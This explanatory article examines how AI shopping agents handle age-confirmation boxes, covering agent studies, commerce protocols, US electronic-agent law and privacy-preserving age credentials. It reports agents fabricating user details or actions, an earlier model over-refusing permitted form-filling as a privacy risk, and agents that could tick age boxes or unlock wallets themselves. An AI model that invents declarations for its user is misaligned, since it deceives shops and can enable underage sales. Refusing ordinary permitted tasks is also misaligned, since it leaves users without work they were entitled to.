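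## What an agent may state about its user

When an agent orders wine from an American shop, someone often has to tick a box marked "I am over 21" before the order will go through. The user may have asked for two bottles of Rioja without mentioning their age.

The "I" on the form can only mean the user, so by ticking the box the agent makes a statement about someone else. That statement can come from four places:

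- **Repetition.** The user wrote "I'm 34" earlier in the chat, or typed a birth date when opening the account.
- **Inference.** The user has mentioned a mortgage and two children at secondary school, so is very probably over 21.
- **Invention.** Nothing in the chat or the account bears on age, and the agent ticks the box because the order can't continue otherwise.
- **A verified result.** A service checked the user's driving licence and reported that the user is at least 21.

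Invention is mainly a problem with agents, because people who tick the box themselves know how old they are.

The shop receives the same tick in all four cases. Even a verified result becomes just a claim when an agent reports it with a tick, because a tick has no signature, date or issuer. An agent with good proof of age needs another way to send it to the shop.

### Is the agent only passing on a message?

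An agent has a reasonable defence for ticking the box. If a user dictates a form to a friend and the friend writes "34", nobody thinks the friend has vouched for the user's age. The shop chose to ask for a claim that it doesn't check. Self-declaration was weak before agents existed, and an agent that refused to tick the box would inconvenience adults without stopping a teenager, who can tick it by hand.

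This defence works only if the user has made the statement. A user who only asks for two bottles of Rioja hasn't made it. If the agent inferred from the order that the user is allowed to buy wine, it would tick the box for every wine order, including one from a fifteen-year-old.

A birth date stored in the account is better evidence of age, but the user entered it for another purpose, and someone else may be using the account. A teenager who ticks the shop's age box by hand knows the statement is false, and some will hesitate. If an agent copies the stored date without asking, it may give the shop a false declaration that nobody decided to make for this purchase.

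An age-confirmation box is for the user's own declaration, so an agent should not tick it based on an inference. An agent that infers a user is an adult from a mortgage in their account will usually be right, but on a family account the mortgage may belong to the user's parents.

An agent should therefore tick the box only if the user has stated or confirmed their age for this order. If not, it should ask. "How old are you?" is a better question than "Are you over 21?", which reveals the answer needed to buy the wine. The agent can ask when it presents the price for approval, so the question takes the user only a few seconds. The answer is still a claim, but the user is making it rather than the agent. If the chat contains clear evidence that the user is under 21, the agent should not tick the box, whatever the user answers.

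### Do agents ask, or make things up?

No published study appears to have tested how often agents tick an age box for a user whose age they don't know. The most similar test is in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), where a user tells an agent to install software and tick the box marked "I have read and agree". The agent fails if it ticks the box without reading the agreement or noticing its harmful clauses. As with an age box, the tick can be false even though the user wanted the agent to get past the box.

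Other studies have looked at missing form fields and barriers on web pages. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and gave agents ten tasks, such as taking out a subscription or entering a prize draw. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. Each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 300 runs.

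In early trials the models regularly refused steps that needed payment data they didn't have, so the researchers supplied a fictitious email address, password and card. The agents did not make up card numbers, security codes or addresses, but they freely made up less sensitive details, such as names in form fields, though the study gives no count. The same habit could lead an agent to tick an age box without knowing the user's age, because a tick looks as harmless as an invented first name, but it can help a minor buy alcohol.

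The same experiment included a cookie notice that blocked the page until the agent responded, much as an age pop-up does. Claude and Gemini accepted it in all ten runs and GPT-4o in eight. None opened the detailed settings, where they could have declined. No agent accepted the notice when it used obviously manipulative language, but most age pop-ups don't use such language. The result shows only that the agents readily clicked through a barrier, because accepting cookies isn't a statement of fact.

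They also bought a subscription when entering a prize draw meant buying one. GPT-4o and Claude did so in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. An agent that buys a subscription to complete its task might well tick a box for the same reason.

### Training an agent to ask

Later work shows that developers can train agents to handle missing facts differently. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe three small web-browsing models from Microsoft, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers classify each task by three conditions:

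- The user has given permission for any irreversible step, such as submitting a form.
- The user has specified the task fully, for example with the dates of a flight.
- The user has supplied all the personal information that the task requires.

Each of the three conditions may or may not hold, which gives eight cases. If a user writes "Sign me up, here are my name and email, you can submit it", the agent should fill in what it has, ask for anything missing and then submit. If the user hasn't given permission to submit, the agent should also ask before submitting. Separating permission from the user's details is useful when an agent orders wine, because a user who says "go ahead and order" has given permission but has not stated an age.

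To teach this behaviour, the researchers collected 8,505 runs on 133 real online forms. One instance of GPT-5.4 filled in the forms and another played the user. In one run, the user wants to submit a colleague's performance review but hasn't said what the colleague could do better, which the form requires. The agent asks the user for this, enters the reply word for word, and submits the form without asking for permission again because the user has already given it.

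The agent asks at least one question in 71% of these runs. This figure does not measure how often agents ask in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to include missing information and kept only runs that passed their checks.

The previous model in the series was too cautious. It completed none of the test forms for which the user had supplied all the information and approved submission, refusing nearly all of them as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new examples completed about 80%, so training can reduce needless refusals. Because these forms had no missing facts, the test doesn't show whether the agent will ask for an age it doesn't have.

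Awadallah and colleagues also had a judge model look for errors in runs on WebTailBench, their set of everyday web tasks. One category, "action fabrication", covers agents that claim to have done something with no evidence that it was possible, and includes inventing information about the user:

| Model | Runs with action fabrication |
|---|---|
| Fara1.5, 4 billion parameters | 6.6% |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion parameters | 3.9% |
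| Fara1.5, 27 billion parameters | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |

The larger Fara models did better, and GPT-5.4 hardly ever made this error. The percentages appear to be shares of the runs that contained some error, not of all runs, and invented user details account for only part of them. None of the agents could consult a user. The researchers removed GPT-5.4's question-asking tool and answered each question from a Fara model with a fixed instruction to continue without making anything up.

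Scoring methods can also encourage agents to make up personal data. The original WebTailBench penalised an agent for stopping at the customer details page, even if it could complete the purchase only by inventing those details. Training an agent to maximise that score would have taught it to fill in whatever the shop's form required. The revised version counts stopping at that page as a success.

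*Fara-7B* (2025) reports that the previous model halted before the critical step in 19 of 23 tasks, and the newer models halt at a similar rate. But an agent that stops before payment may already have ticked the age box, because the box usually comes before the final step and a tick is easy to undo. If the approval screen shows only the bottles and the price, the user approves the order without seeing the age declaration, so the screen should show the declaration too.

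### The newest models still ask rarely

Studies from October 2026 suggest that stronger models don't reliably ask for missing information either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents with simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

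On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, compared with 16% when the user told them to act. Agents are therefore probably least likely to mention the age box to users who say "just order it."

*AM-Bench* (2026) removed parts of the user's instructions or made them vague. When the goal was unclear, agents' completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some paused to ask. When a constraint was missing, they completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the checks for that constraint. An unmentioned age limit resembles a missing constraint more than an unclear goal, because an agent told exactly which wine to buy has no obvious reason to stop.

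These results concern users' preferences, not facts that users must declare, and an age box at least shows the agent an explicit question. Researchers could easily test how agents handle an age box by copying a wine shop's website and giving agents users who have stated their age, users who have not mentioned it, and users who have revealed in passing that they are sixteen. Until someone runs such a test, a shop has no basis for assuming that an agent asked its user before ticking the box.

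An agent can fill an empty field without asking the user. *GapLeak* (2026) describes how the agent can often still access the missing information in more sensitive sources that the task didn't authorise it to use.

### Claims and signals in the Universal Commerce Protocol

A tick box can't distinguish a claim from a proof, but an interface designed for software can. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for orders that AI platforms place with shops, which Google and several large retailers launched in January 2026. The part that covers checkout, UCP's *Checkout Capability*, has a released version from April 2026 and a newer draft. Both sort what the platform tells the shop about the user by who stands behind it:

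| Field | Typical contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `buyer` | Name, email address, phone number | Reported by the buyer |
| `context.eligibility` | Loyalty membership, a benefit of a particular payment card | Claimed by the buyer, and not yet verified |
| `signals` | Internet address, browser type | Observed by the platform, or attested by a third party in a way the shop can verify |

The standard forbids platforms from putting the buyer's own claims in `signals`. A birth date the user typed into ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't belong there, however long the platform has had it on file. A signed result from an age-check service could qualify because the shop can verify the signature itself, but the platform and the shop would need to agree on a format. An age the platform predicted from the user's chats is a poor fit because the platform observed only the chats, not the age.

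The specification describes the entries in `context.eligibility` as "claims, not verified facts". The shop may act on a claim provisionally, for example by showing member prices, but it must not complete the order until it has verified the claim or the platform has withdrawn it. If an accepted claim is still unverified when the order is about to be completed, the shop returns an `eligibility_invalid` error.

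In the released version's example, the platform claims a store-card benefit for the user, and the shop applies member prices. When the user then pays with a different card, the platform can either ask them to switch to the store card or drop the claim and accept the ordinary price.

### How the student discount works

The draft adds "actions", which are tasks that must be finished before a particular part of the checkout can go ahead. Its example is a student discount, using an invented verification service:

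1. The platform opens a checkout and claims that the buyer is a student. The claim must not identify the buyer, so it contains no name or student number.
2. The shop recognises the claim and provisionally applies a 10% discount, worth $5. It also returns a verification action with a link, and the checkout's status stays at `incomplete`.
3. The platform starts the verification process behind the link. The shop receives the result through a separate channel.
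4. The platform asks the shop for the current state of the checkout. If the proof was valid, the action has disappeared and the discount is final.
5. If the proof was not valid, the shop returns `eligibility_invalid`. The platform can try again with valid proof, or withdraw the claim and let the shop recalculate the price.

The separate channel is the most valuable part of this design because the shop doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of the check. An agent that falsely claims its user is a student loses the discount before payment.

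### The same steps for a wine order

UCP's eligibility claims were meant for benefits such as discounts, and two of their rules would be unsafe for alcohol. The first lets a platform withdraw an unproven claim and continue the checkout. That works for a student discount, because a customer who can't prove their status just pays $5 more, but a customer who can't prove their age must not get the wine. Under the second rule, a claim the shop doesn't recognise must not block the checkout, so a shop with no age control of its own would ignore an unfamiliar "over 21" claim and sell the wine anyway.

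The shop should therefore attach the age check to the bottle, not to the buyer's claim. The following is an illustration of how that could work, not a procedure that UCP defines:

1. The platform opens a checkout with two bottles of Rioja and a corkscrew. It makes no claim about age.
2. The shop sees that the basket contains alcohol and returns an age-check action. It would do this even if the platform had claimed that the user was over 21.
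3. The user follows the link on their phone and proves to an age-check service that they are at least 21.
4. The service sends the result to the shop, which removes the action.
5. The user reviews the order and approves it.

If the user can't prove their age, the platform can remove the wine from the order and still buy the corkscrew. The agent never has to state the user's age. The shop would not accept the order until the age check was complete, so the timing would also fit the English rule that the check must come before the warehouse sets the bottles aside.

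The recipient's age needs to be handled separately from the user's. UCP lets a shop attach notices to products, such as allergen warnings, which the platform must display beside the product and may not hide. A wine shop could use one to tell the user that an adult with ID must be at home for the delivery. Without the notice, an agent might leave that condition out of its order summary.

### When the agent has to hand over

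If a shop and a platform share no age-check service, the shop can set the checkout's status to `requires_escalation`. This status means that the shop needs something its software interface can't collect, or that the buyer has to step in. The shop must also supply a `continue_url`, a link to its own checkout page, which should open with the basket intact.

UCP distinguishes two reasons for this handover. With `requires_buyer_input`, the order is incomplete because the shop lacks some information. With `requires_buyer_review`, the order is complete but a policy or regulation requires the buyer to authorise it. A missing age check belongs under `requires_buyer_input`, because a buyer's approval doesn't prove that they are an adult. Before handing over, the platform should correct any errors it can, such as a badly formatted phone number.

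The handover protects the shop only if a person takes over. An agent that controls the user's browser could open the linked page and tick "I am over 21". The shop should put an age check on that page that requires the user's document, face or phone.

UCP normally requires the user to review and place every order on a trusted screen, unless both sides support signed mandates. That approval is evidence that the user authorized the order, but it doesn't establish the user's age.

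### How the Agentic Commerce Protocol compares

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. It works similarly. The platform opens a checkout at the shop, updates it and sends a payment token. The first version had fields for the buyer's name, email address and phone number, but no separate field for unverified claims about eligibility. The shop could report that a field was missing, or that the buyer had to sign in or authenticate a card payment.

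The protocol's payment rules limit a token to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry date, but they don't restrict who may buy. A wine shop using the protocol's first version would have had to check age by other means, for instance by having the customer sign in to an account that the shop had already verified. This hardly mattered inside ChatGPT, because OpenAI's rules keep alcohol out of its shopping features. It would matter more to a platform that adopted the protocol and allowed wine.

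### Whose statement is it in American law?

Suppose an agent ticks the age-confirmation box without asking the user, the shop ships the wine, and the user turns out to be nineteen. American law is fairly clear on whether software can make a contract for someone, but much less clear on whether the user has lied about their age.

The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's briefing *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably bind their users this way, because the Act's definition of an electronic agent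 covers many technologies.

A separate provision determines whose act a click is. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which a shop can show in any manner, including by pointing to a security procedure. Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* adds the act of "the person's electronic agent", so it expressly covers a click by the user's agent. In Massachusetts, the shop would have to argue that an act of the user's software is the user's own act. The official commentary on UETA supports that view.

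Federal law also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". *The Load Bearing Word*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, points out that the statute does not define what makes an action attributable.

Lawyers disagree about how far these rules reach. In *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, Patel (2026) says it is still an open question whether an agent's click binds the user. He notes that broad instructions leave a less detailed record of what the user agreed to. He also discusses a preliminary injunction that Amazon won against the AI company Perplexity in March 2026, in which the court held that a user's permission doesn't override a shop's ban on an agent. That ruling concerns access to the shop's website and doesn't decide who is responsible for a false statement that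 an agent makes on a website that lets it in.

A user might also try to undo the purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that UETA lets customers reverse a transaction if the electronic agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error, and recommends that providers let users review orders before they are placed. As worded, the provision covers errors that people make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it applies more clearly to a mistake in using a shop's ordering software than to a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

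None of this makes the sale to the nineteen-year-old lawful. Under UETA, a record's effect depends on the circumstances and other law, and under Maine's version, the substantive law applicable to a contract determines its terms. A nineteen-year-old can make a binding contract in most states but cannot legally buy wine in any of them. Attributing the tick to the user establishes who made the statement, but the state's alcohol law determines whether the shop could rely on it.

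It is also uncertain whether the user has misrepresented their age. Lying normally requires knowing that a statement is false, and this user never saw the box. The agent isn't a legal person, and the platform may not have known the user's age. The answer could affect whether a seventeen-year-old can cancel the contract. Minors usually can, but some states restrict that right for those who lied about their age, and it isn't clear that an agent's unprompted tick would count as the minor's lie.

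Patel advises companies to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent saw and why it acted. For an age box, the useful entry is the agent's question and the user's reply. If the agent asked "How old are you?" and the user falsely answered "22", a log of that exchange clearly shows that the user made the false statement. If the log shows only a ticked box, the shop, the platform and the user can each blame one of the others.

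## Proving an attribute without revealing identity

An agent can use a credential from an issuer, such as a licensing authority or a bank, to prove that its user is old enough to buy something. The issuer verifies the user's birth date and signs the credential, which the user keeps in a wallet on their phone. When a wine shop asks whether the customer is over 18, the wallet sends an answer with the issuer's signature. The shop checks the signature itself, so it doesn't have to trust the agent, and the agent never handles the birth date.

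An ordinary digital signature covers a whole document and no longer matches if a single character changes or goes missing. To check the signature on a record of someone's name, address and birth date, a shop would need the complete record, even if it wanted only one fact. Selective disclosure avoids this by having the issuer sign a list of digests instead of the facts.

### One field out of three

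SD-JWT (selective disclosure for JSON Web Tokens) is a common format for such credentials, and some of the signed mandates that record an agent's authority use it too. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a digest of fixed length. The same text always gives the same digest, a small change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the digest.

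Suppose a licensing authority issues a credential to Ana Moreno, who is 34:

| Field | Value | Salt | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| `family_name` | Moreno | k7Qp | 3f9a |
| `birthdate` | 1992-03-14 | Zx2m | b81c |
| `over_18` | true | t9Lw | 07de |

The salt is a random string that the issuer picks separately for each field. The four-character digests are made up for this example. Real ones usually have 43 characters.

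1. The issuer joins each salt, field name and value into one piece of text, such as `["t9Lw", "over_18", true]`.
2. It hashes each text, which gives the three digests.
3. It puts the digests in a list, adds its own name and an expiry date, and signs the list. Ana's wallet receives the signed list and the three texts.
4. When Ana buys wine, the wallet sends the shop the signed list and the text for `over_18`, but not the other two texts.
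5. The shop checks the signature on the list, hashes the text it received and gets 07de. Because 07de is in the list, the shop knows that the issuer certified Ana as over 18.

If Ana's younger brother changes the `false` in his credential to `true`, the edited text will hash to something like 5c40, which isn't in his signed list.

The salt stops the shop from guessing the hidden fields. Without it, the shop could hash all of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in the past hundred years and see which one gives b81c. A laptop would finish in well under a second. A real salt typically has 128 random bits, so the shop would have to try each date with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible salts, which no computer can do. The shop can still see that the credential has two other fields, though issuers can add decoy digests to obscure the number.

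Nobody can calculate an age from b81c, so the issuer has to decide in advance which facts the credential can prove. Ana's credential can prove to a British wine shop that she is over 18. An American shop needs proof that she is over 21, which she could give only by revealing her full birth date.

### Age fields on a mobile driving licence

ISO/IEC 18013-5, the international standard for driving licences on phones, has fields for proving age. Each is named `age_over_NN`, where NN is a two-digit age, and contains only "true" or "false". The issuer chooses which ages to include. The licence protects its fields with salted digests and a signature, much as SD-JWT does. Its data format, mdoc, also works for other credentials, including the EU's proof of age.

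If a seller asks about an age that the licence doesn't include, the wallet can answer with another field if one settles the question. Suppose a licence has fields for 18 and 25, and an American shop asks about 21. A 34-year-old can show that they are over 25, and a 17-year-old's licence shows that they are not over 18. A 23-year-old's licence shows that they are over 18 but not over 25, which doesn't establish whether they are over 21, so they would have to reveal their birth date or shop elsewhere.

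Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a good deal if a seller asks for several. A seller who learns that a customer is over 30 but not over 35 knows the customer's age to within five years. A wine shop has no reason to ask about more than one age.

The issuer fixes each answer when it signs the credential. Someone who turns 18 on Saturday will still have a credential that lists "18 or over" as false on Sunday unless the wallet has fetched a new one. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* (2026) notes that users of the EU's app will need to verify again at 15, 16 and 18.

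### How a signature can link two purchases

Selective disclosure hides Ana's birth date from the wine shop, but it doesn't make her anonymous. Each time her wallet uses the credential, it sends the same list with the same signature. The list usually includes a public key that belongs to her phone. These values contain no personal information, but they are unique, so they work like a serial number.

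Suppose Ana proves her age to a wine shop and later to a dating site. Only the wine shop knows her name, because it has to deliver the wine. If the two companies compare signatures, or sell their records to the same data broker, someone can put Ana's name to the dating profile. A system has unlinkability if nobody can make that match. Agents make this property more important, since an agent may use a credential at more shops than its user would have visited.

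### Thirty credentials, each used once

One remedy is to use each credential only once. The issuer signs a batch of copies, each with fresh salts and a new signature, and the wallet deletes each copy after showing it to one seller. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, a security analysis of the EU age verification solution, recommends batches of 30 proofs, valid for at most three months. The proofs in a batch have matching timestamps, because an expiry time exact to the second could identify a user almost as well as a signature.

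Thirty proofs in three months is plenty for someone who buys wine weekly, but an agent that requested a proof at each of ten shops while comparing prices would use up the batch in three orders. The user would then have to verify their age again. An agent should therefore request a proof only after it has chosen a shop.

Single-use proofs prevent two shops from matching their records, but a shop and the issuer can still match theirs. The issuer created every signature for a person it had identified. If it kept copies, a shop could send it a signature and get a name back. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues that batches of single-use proofs make tracking harder but not impossible, and that cooperation between shops and issuers could be mandatory.

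The European Commission rates the risk as low, because a supervised issuer would have to secretly keep records and a seller would have to help. But EDRi points out a weakness in the specification, which says issuers don't have to store permanent information about the proofs but doesn't forbid it.

### Proving that a valid credential exists

With a zero-knowledge proof, the credential stays on the phone. The wallet carries out the checks that the shop would have made and sends a mathematical proof that they succeeded. The statement it proves is roughly the following:

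There is a credential C with a signature s, such that

- s is a trusted issuer's valid signature on C;
- C contains `age_over_18 = true`;
- C has not expired; and
- the phone whose key is in C has signed this shop's request.

The shop knows its own request, the date and which issuers it trusts, but it never receives C or s. If the proof system is sound, someone without such a credential has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. "Zero knowledge" means, roughly, that anyone told only that the statement was true could have simulated what the shop receives, so the shop learns nothing else from the proof. Each proof also contains fresh randomness, so shops and the issuer have no unique value to match.

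The EU solution uses Longfellow, a Google system that works with a standard type of signature that issuers already use. It is fairly new, although several outside groups reviewed it in 2025. Google's *Reviews* states that the latest release addresses every issue raised by one of them, the security firm Trail of Bits. One issue concerned the circuit, a file that defines what the proof checks. A seller whose software used a faulty circuit might accept false proofs. Google's library relies on the seller's software to confirm at start-up that it has the right circuit, so a seller that skips this check has weaker protection.

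| | Single-use credential | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller learns | The user is over 18, and which issuer signed, which usually reveals the country | The user is over 18 |
| What the issuer learns | The user's identity at enrolment, but not where the user shops | The same |
| What the wallet app handles | The proofs, and the name of each website that asks | The same |
| If two sellers compare records | They find no match | They find no match |
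| If seller and issuer collude | They can identify the user if the issuer kept copies | They have no signature to match |

The table assumes that the issuer can't see inside the wallet. The European Commission's *Commission makes available age verification blueprint* promised in July 2025 that separate entities would handle issuance and presentation. But according to EDRi, the specification recommends that the issuer also provide the app. An issuer that controls the app could make it report which websites ask for proofs, and a zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this. Researchers can look for such reporting if the code is public, but EDRi says the Danish app includes proprietary code on the phone.

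Other data can also link purchases. The wine shop still has Ana's name and address, and network addresses or the timing of requests may identify her on other sites. If one agent ordered the wine and signed her up to the dating site, the agent's platform can link the two without seeing any signature.

### Enrolment, issuance and presentation in the EU

The EU age verification solution is a technical design with sample apps that governments and companies can adapt. The European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification* lists buying alcohol, accessing pornography and gambling among the solution's uses. Countries can choose from age thresholds of 15, 16 and 18, which is useful because drinking ages differ. Germany, for example, lets people buy beer and wine at 16.

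Users must first enrol. They can sign in with a national electronic identity, or scan a passport or identity card and let the app compare their face with the document's photograph. Biometric Update also mentions enrolling in person at a service counter or through another app that has the user's birth date, such as a bank's.

The issuer then confirms that the request comes from a genuine copy of an approved app and sends a batch of proofs. Each proof contains an answer such as "over 18: true", with no name or birth date. After enrolment, the app holds no other personal data.

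At a shop's checkout, the phone shows the user the website's name and the information requested. The user approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and the app sends a proof that incorporates a random number from the shop's request, so nobody can reuse the proof elsewhere. The shop checks that the issuer is on an official EU list without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't find out where the user shops.

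Any website can request a proof, because the European Commission decided not to require sellers to register. It reasoned that even a website with no need for the proof would learn only an anonymous yes or no.

An agent can request a proof, but the user must approve it. The default method also checks that the user's phone is near the browser displaying the shop's page. An agent that runs its browser in a data centre would probably fail this check, so it should move the checkout to the user's device before requesting the proof.

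### Seven countries, still piloting

The Commission published the first version of the design in July 2025 and on 15 April 2026 announced that the solution was ready. Two weeks later it recommended that each member state have at least one compliant solution by 31 December (Inside Privacy, 2026). The recommendation isn't binding. Countries can offer a separate app or add the feature to their national wallet, according to the European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026).

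With weeks to go, much of this work was still being tested. The November edition of the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* (2026) lists France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as piloting the solution in their national wallets before making it available, and adds instructions for testing the Danish and French versions. Other countries are working on their own versions, and EDRi reports that several governments don't intend to follow the Commission's specifications. So an agent can't yet assume that a user in Madrid, for example, has a working proof of age.

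In April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android, while iPhone users received batches of single-use proofs, according to Biometric Update. The August edition of the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* (2026) made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method, with single-use proofs as a fallback. This largely answers EDRi's complaint that zero-knowledge proofs were optional. The Commission's *Age Verification iOS App* now lists them among the specifications the iPhone app uses, and its *Latest Releases* (2026) shows that the app's October release updated its copy of Longfellow.

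Both sample apps therefore have code for zero-knowledge proofs, but the Commission says both need further work before real use. National apps may not have the feature switched on. *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken*, an analysis by Yivi, which makes a competing wallet, found the feature enabled only in a demonstration version for Android, and found that the sample software for sellers couldn't accept the proofs. The analysis may be out of date, because it was done when the specification still described the cryptography as unreviewed. In France, the team behind the national identity app announced a successful first unlinkability test of its age proof in real conditions, according to Biometric Update's *France Identité app launches sandbox for iOS*.

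Sellers must accept the fallback so that they don't turn away people whose phones can't produce zero-knowledge proofs. These users have less privacy as a result.

### A bypass in two minutes

The day after the April announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore wrote on X that he had hacked the app in less than two minutes, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission still needs to tinker with age verification app*. His criticism concerned security on the phone. Heise online's *EU age verification app* reports that he found unprotected sensitive data and weak safeguards around the PIN and biometric checks, and that the French hacker Baptiste Robert confirmed his findings.

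The Commission replied that it had published the code for developers to test and improve, and promised an updated version for the next day. It also said the researchers had tested an outdated demo, which they denied. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission released a patch and called the flaws "prototype-stage" issues.

That reply is reasonable for a prototype, and the reported flaws didn't allow anyone to forge an issuer's signature. But the European Commission's president had just described the app as technically ready, and national developers were about to build on its code. The Commission lists the risk that a country will deploy sample components unchanged, and many of its reassuring risk ratings hold only if each country completes a long list of security tasks.

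### Can a good proof make up for a weak enrolment?

Yivi identified a more basic problem with the passport route. In the sample app, the phone checks the passport and the user's face, then reports the result to the issuer, which has no independent evidence that either check took place. Yivi has a commercial interest in criticising a rival, but the European Commission concedes that the phone's owner can manipulate these checks and that they don't reach the "substantial" level of assurance the solution requires. Countries are supposed to use a national electronic identity instead, or add document and face checks on a server.

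Checking passports on a server reduces privacy to some extent. Yivi proposes that the phone send the passport's signed data to the issuer, which would verify it, extract the birth date and discard the rest. The issuer would briefly have the user's name, nationality and document number. This seems acceptable, because one supervised organisation would see the data every few months and no shop would see it.

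Zero-knowledge proofs can't correct a mistake made at enrolment, because they show only that an issuer certified the user as over 18, not that the issuer was right. They can also make errors harder to trace. If a wine shop discovers that a fifteen-year-old used a valid proof, it can't tell the issuer which credential was faulty.

The EU specification doesn't require a way to revoke individual proofs, so a wrongly issued batch can remain usable for up to three months. The same applies to proofs forged with a stolen issuer key, unless the EU removes that issuer from its list. The Commission accepts this delay because it considers a yes-or-no answer about age "comparatively low-stakes", but the stakes may be higher for a wine shop that faces prosecution for an underage sale.

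Weak enrolment is a poor reason to send the shop a birth date. A teenager who can fool the issuer with an older brother's passport could just as easily upload a scan of it to the shop, which would then also hold the brother's passport number. Stricter checks by the issuer help, and the shop can still receive only a yes or no.

### Users without the right phone or papers

EDRi objects that the solution excludes people who lack identity documents or a suitable smartphone, or who don't want to undergo facial recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, is particularly concerned about refugees and homeless people, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint*.

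Countries can do more about some of these obstacles than others. Someone who objects to face scans could enrol at a counter or, if their country offers one, with an electronic identity. Neither option helps a person without papers, and everyone needs a phone to store the proof. The sample iPhone app requires iOS 26.2, which many older iPhones can't run. But the Commission chose to allow phones without secure hardware, even though proofs are easier to copy from them.

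The harm to people without a digital wallet depends on whether sellers also accept other evidence. A wine shop can have the delivery driver check a physical ID card at the door, so an agent whose user has no digital wallet should look for a shop that does this.

People with no documents lose more when a sale moves online. A sixty-year-old without papers can buy wine at a counter because the cashier can see that they are old enough, but no issuer in the EU solution can certify their age from their appearance.

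## Linking a proof to the right person and purchase

Sixteen-year-old Tom tells an agent to order two bottles of wine. When the shop asks for proof of age, he picks up his nineteen-year-old sister Ella's phone, types her PIN and sends the shop her proof. The issuer checked Ella's passport properly, and the proof has a valid signature and hasn't expired, but it shows Ella's age when Tom is the one buying the wine.

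The failure was in binding, the evidence that a credential belongs to the person presenting it. Better cryptography in the proof would not have helped, because even a zero-knowledge proof would have shown only that Ella's credential contains an "over 18" claim.

An order through an agent relies on four links, and any of them can break while the others hold:

| Link | How it could break in Ella and Tom's house | What protects it |
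|---|---|---|
| Credential to device | Tom copies Ella's credential to his own phone | A secret key that never leaves Ella's phone |
| Device to person | Tom unlocks Ella's phone with her PIN | A live comparison with Ella's face |
| Proof to this transaction | Tom's agent resends a proof from Ella's order last week | A fresh challenge and a named recipient |
| Buyer to recipient | Ella orders wine for herself and Tom answers the door | An ID check by the driver |

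The first link is the easiest to secure. The issuer puts a public key in Ella's credential, and her phone keeps the matching private key and signs with it each time she presents the credential. Tom can't produce that signature from a copy of the credential. *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0* (Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025), a standard for requesting proofs from wallets, calls this cryptographic holder binding. It also covers other ways to link a credential to its holder, such as the portrait in a mobile driving licence or the name and birth date on a diploma.

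A cinema ticket may have no binding to the holder's phone. The standard lets a seller accept a credential without the phone's signature, but the seller then takes the risk that someone has copied it. That risk is fine for a cinema, but a wine shop that did the same might accept copies of one sixth-former's "over 18" credential from younger pupils.

### Face, PIN and photo

The phone's signature shows that Ella's phone took part, not who was holding it. The English and Welsh alcohol rules of September 2026 therefore require the service to confirm that the age information relates to the person presenting it. They don't prescribe a method, but OfDIA's *How can a business be confident that a digital proof of age* (2026) describes two:

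- The service compares the customer's face, in real time, with a reference image from when the customer set up the proof.
- The customer enters a PIN, and the service sends a photo to the till, where staff compare it with the person in front of them.

Either method would probably stop Tom at a counter, unless he looks a lot like his sister. The second is less effective online, because no member of staff can compare him with the photo, and the PIN won't stop him because he knows it. To stop him, an online seller needs to use the live face comparison or have the photo checked on delivery.

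Stakeholders have asked OfDIA about this case, in which an older sibling deliberately shares a proof with a younger one. OfDIA expects providers to manage the risk and show that their approach is robust enough, and it expects sellers to do their own due diligence. Sellers can't rely on the government's register alone, because a registered service may still fail to meet the alcohol rules. A wine shop should at least ask a provider whether it compares faces at every purchase or only when the customer sets up the proof.

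### When software does the presenting

An agent has no age or face, so it can't be "the person presenting" a proof. The safest reading of that phrase is that the user presents the proof by approving it on their own phone, while the agent only arranges for the shop's request to reach that phone. The phrase is much harder to apply if the agent shows a proof it stored earlier, because no person presents anything when the agent places the order.

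A shop may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent approved a request. Aravind (2026) proposes a new technical standard in *Operator-of-Record* and observes that sellers treat the phone's signature as evidence that a person saw and approved the request, since people usually unlock a wallet with a PIN or fingerprint first. An agent operating the wallet can perform the same unlock, and the resulting signature is cryptographically identical.

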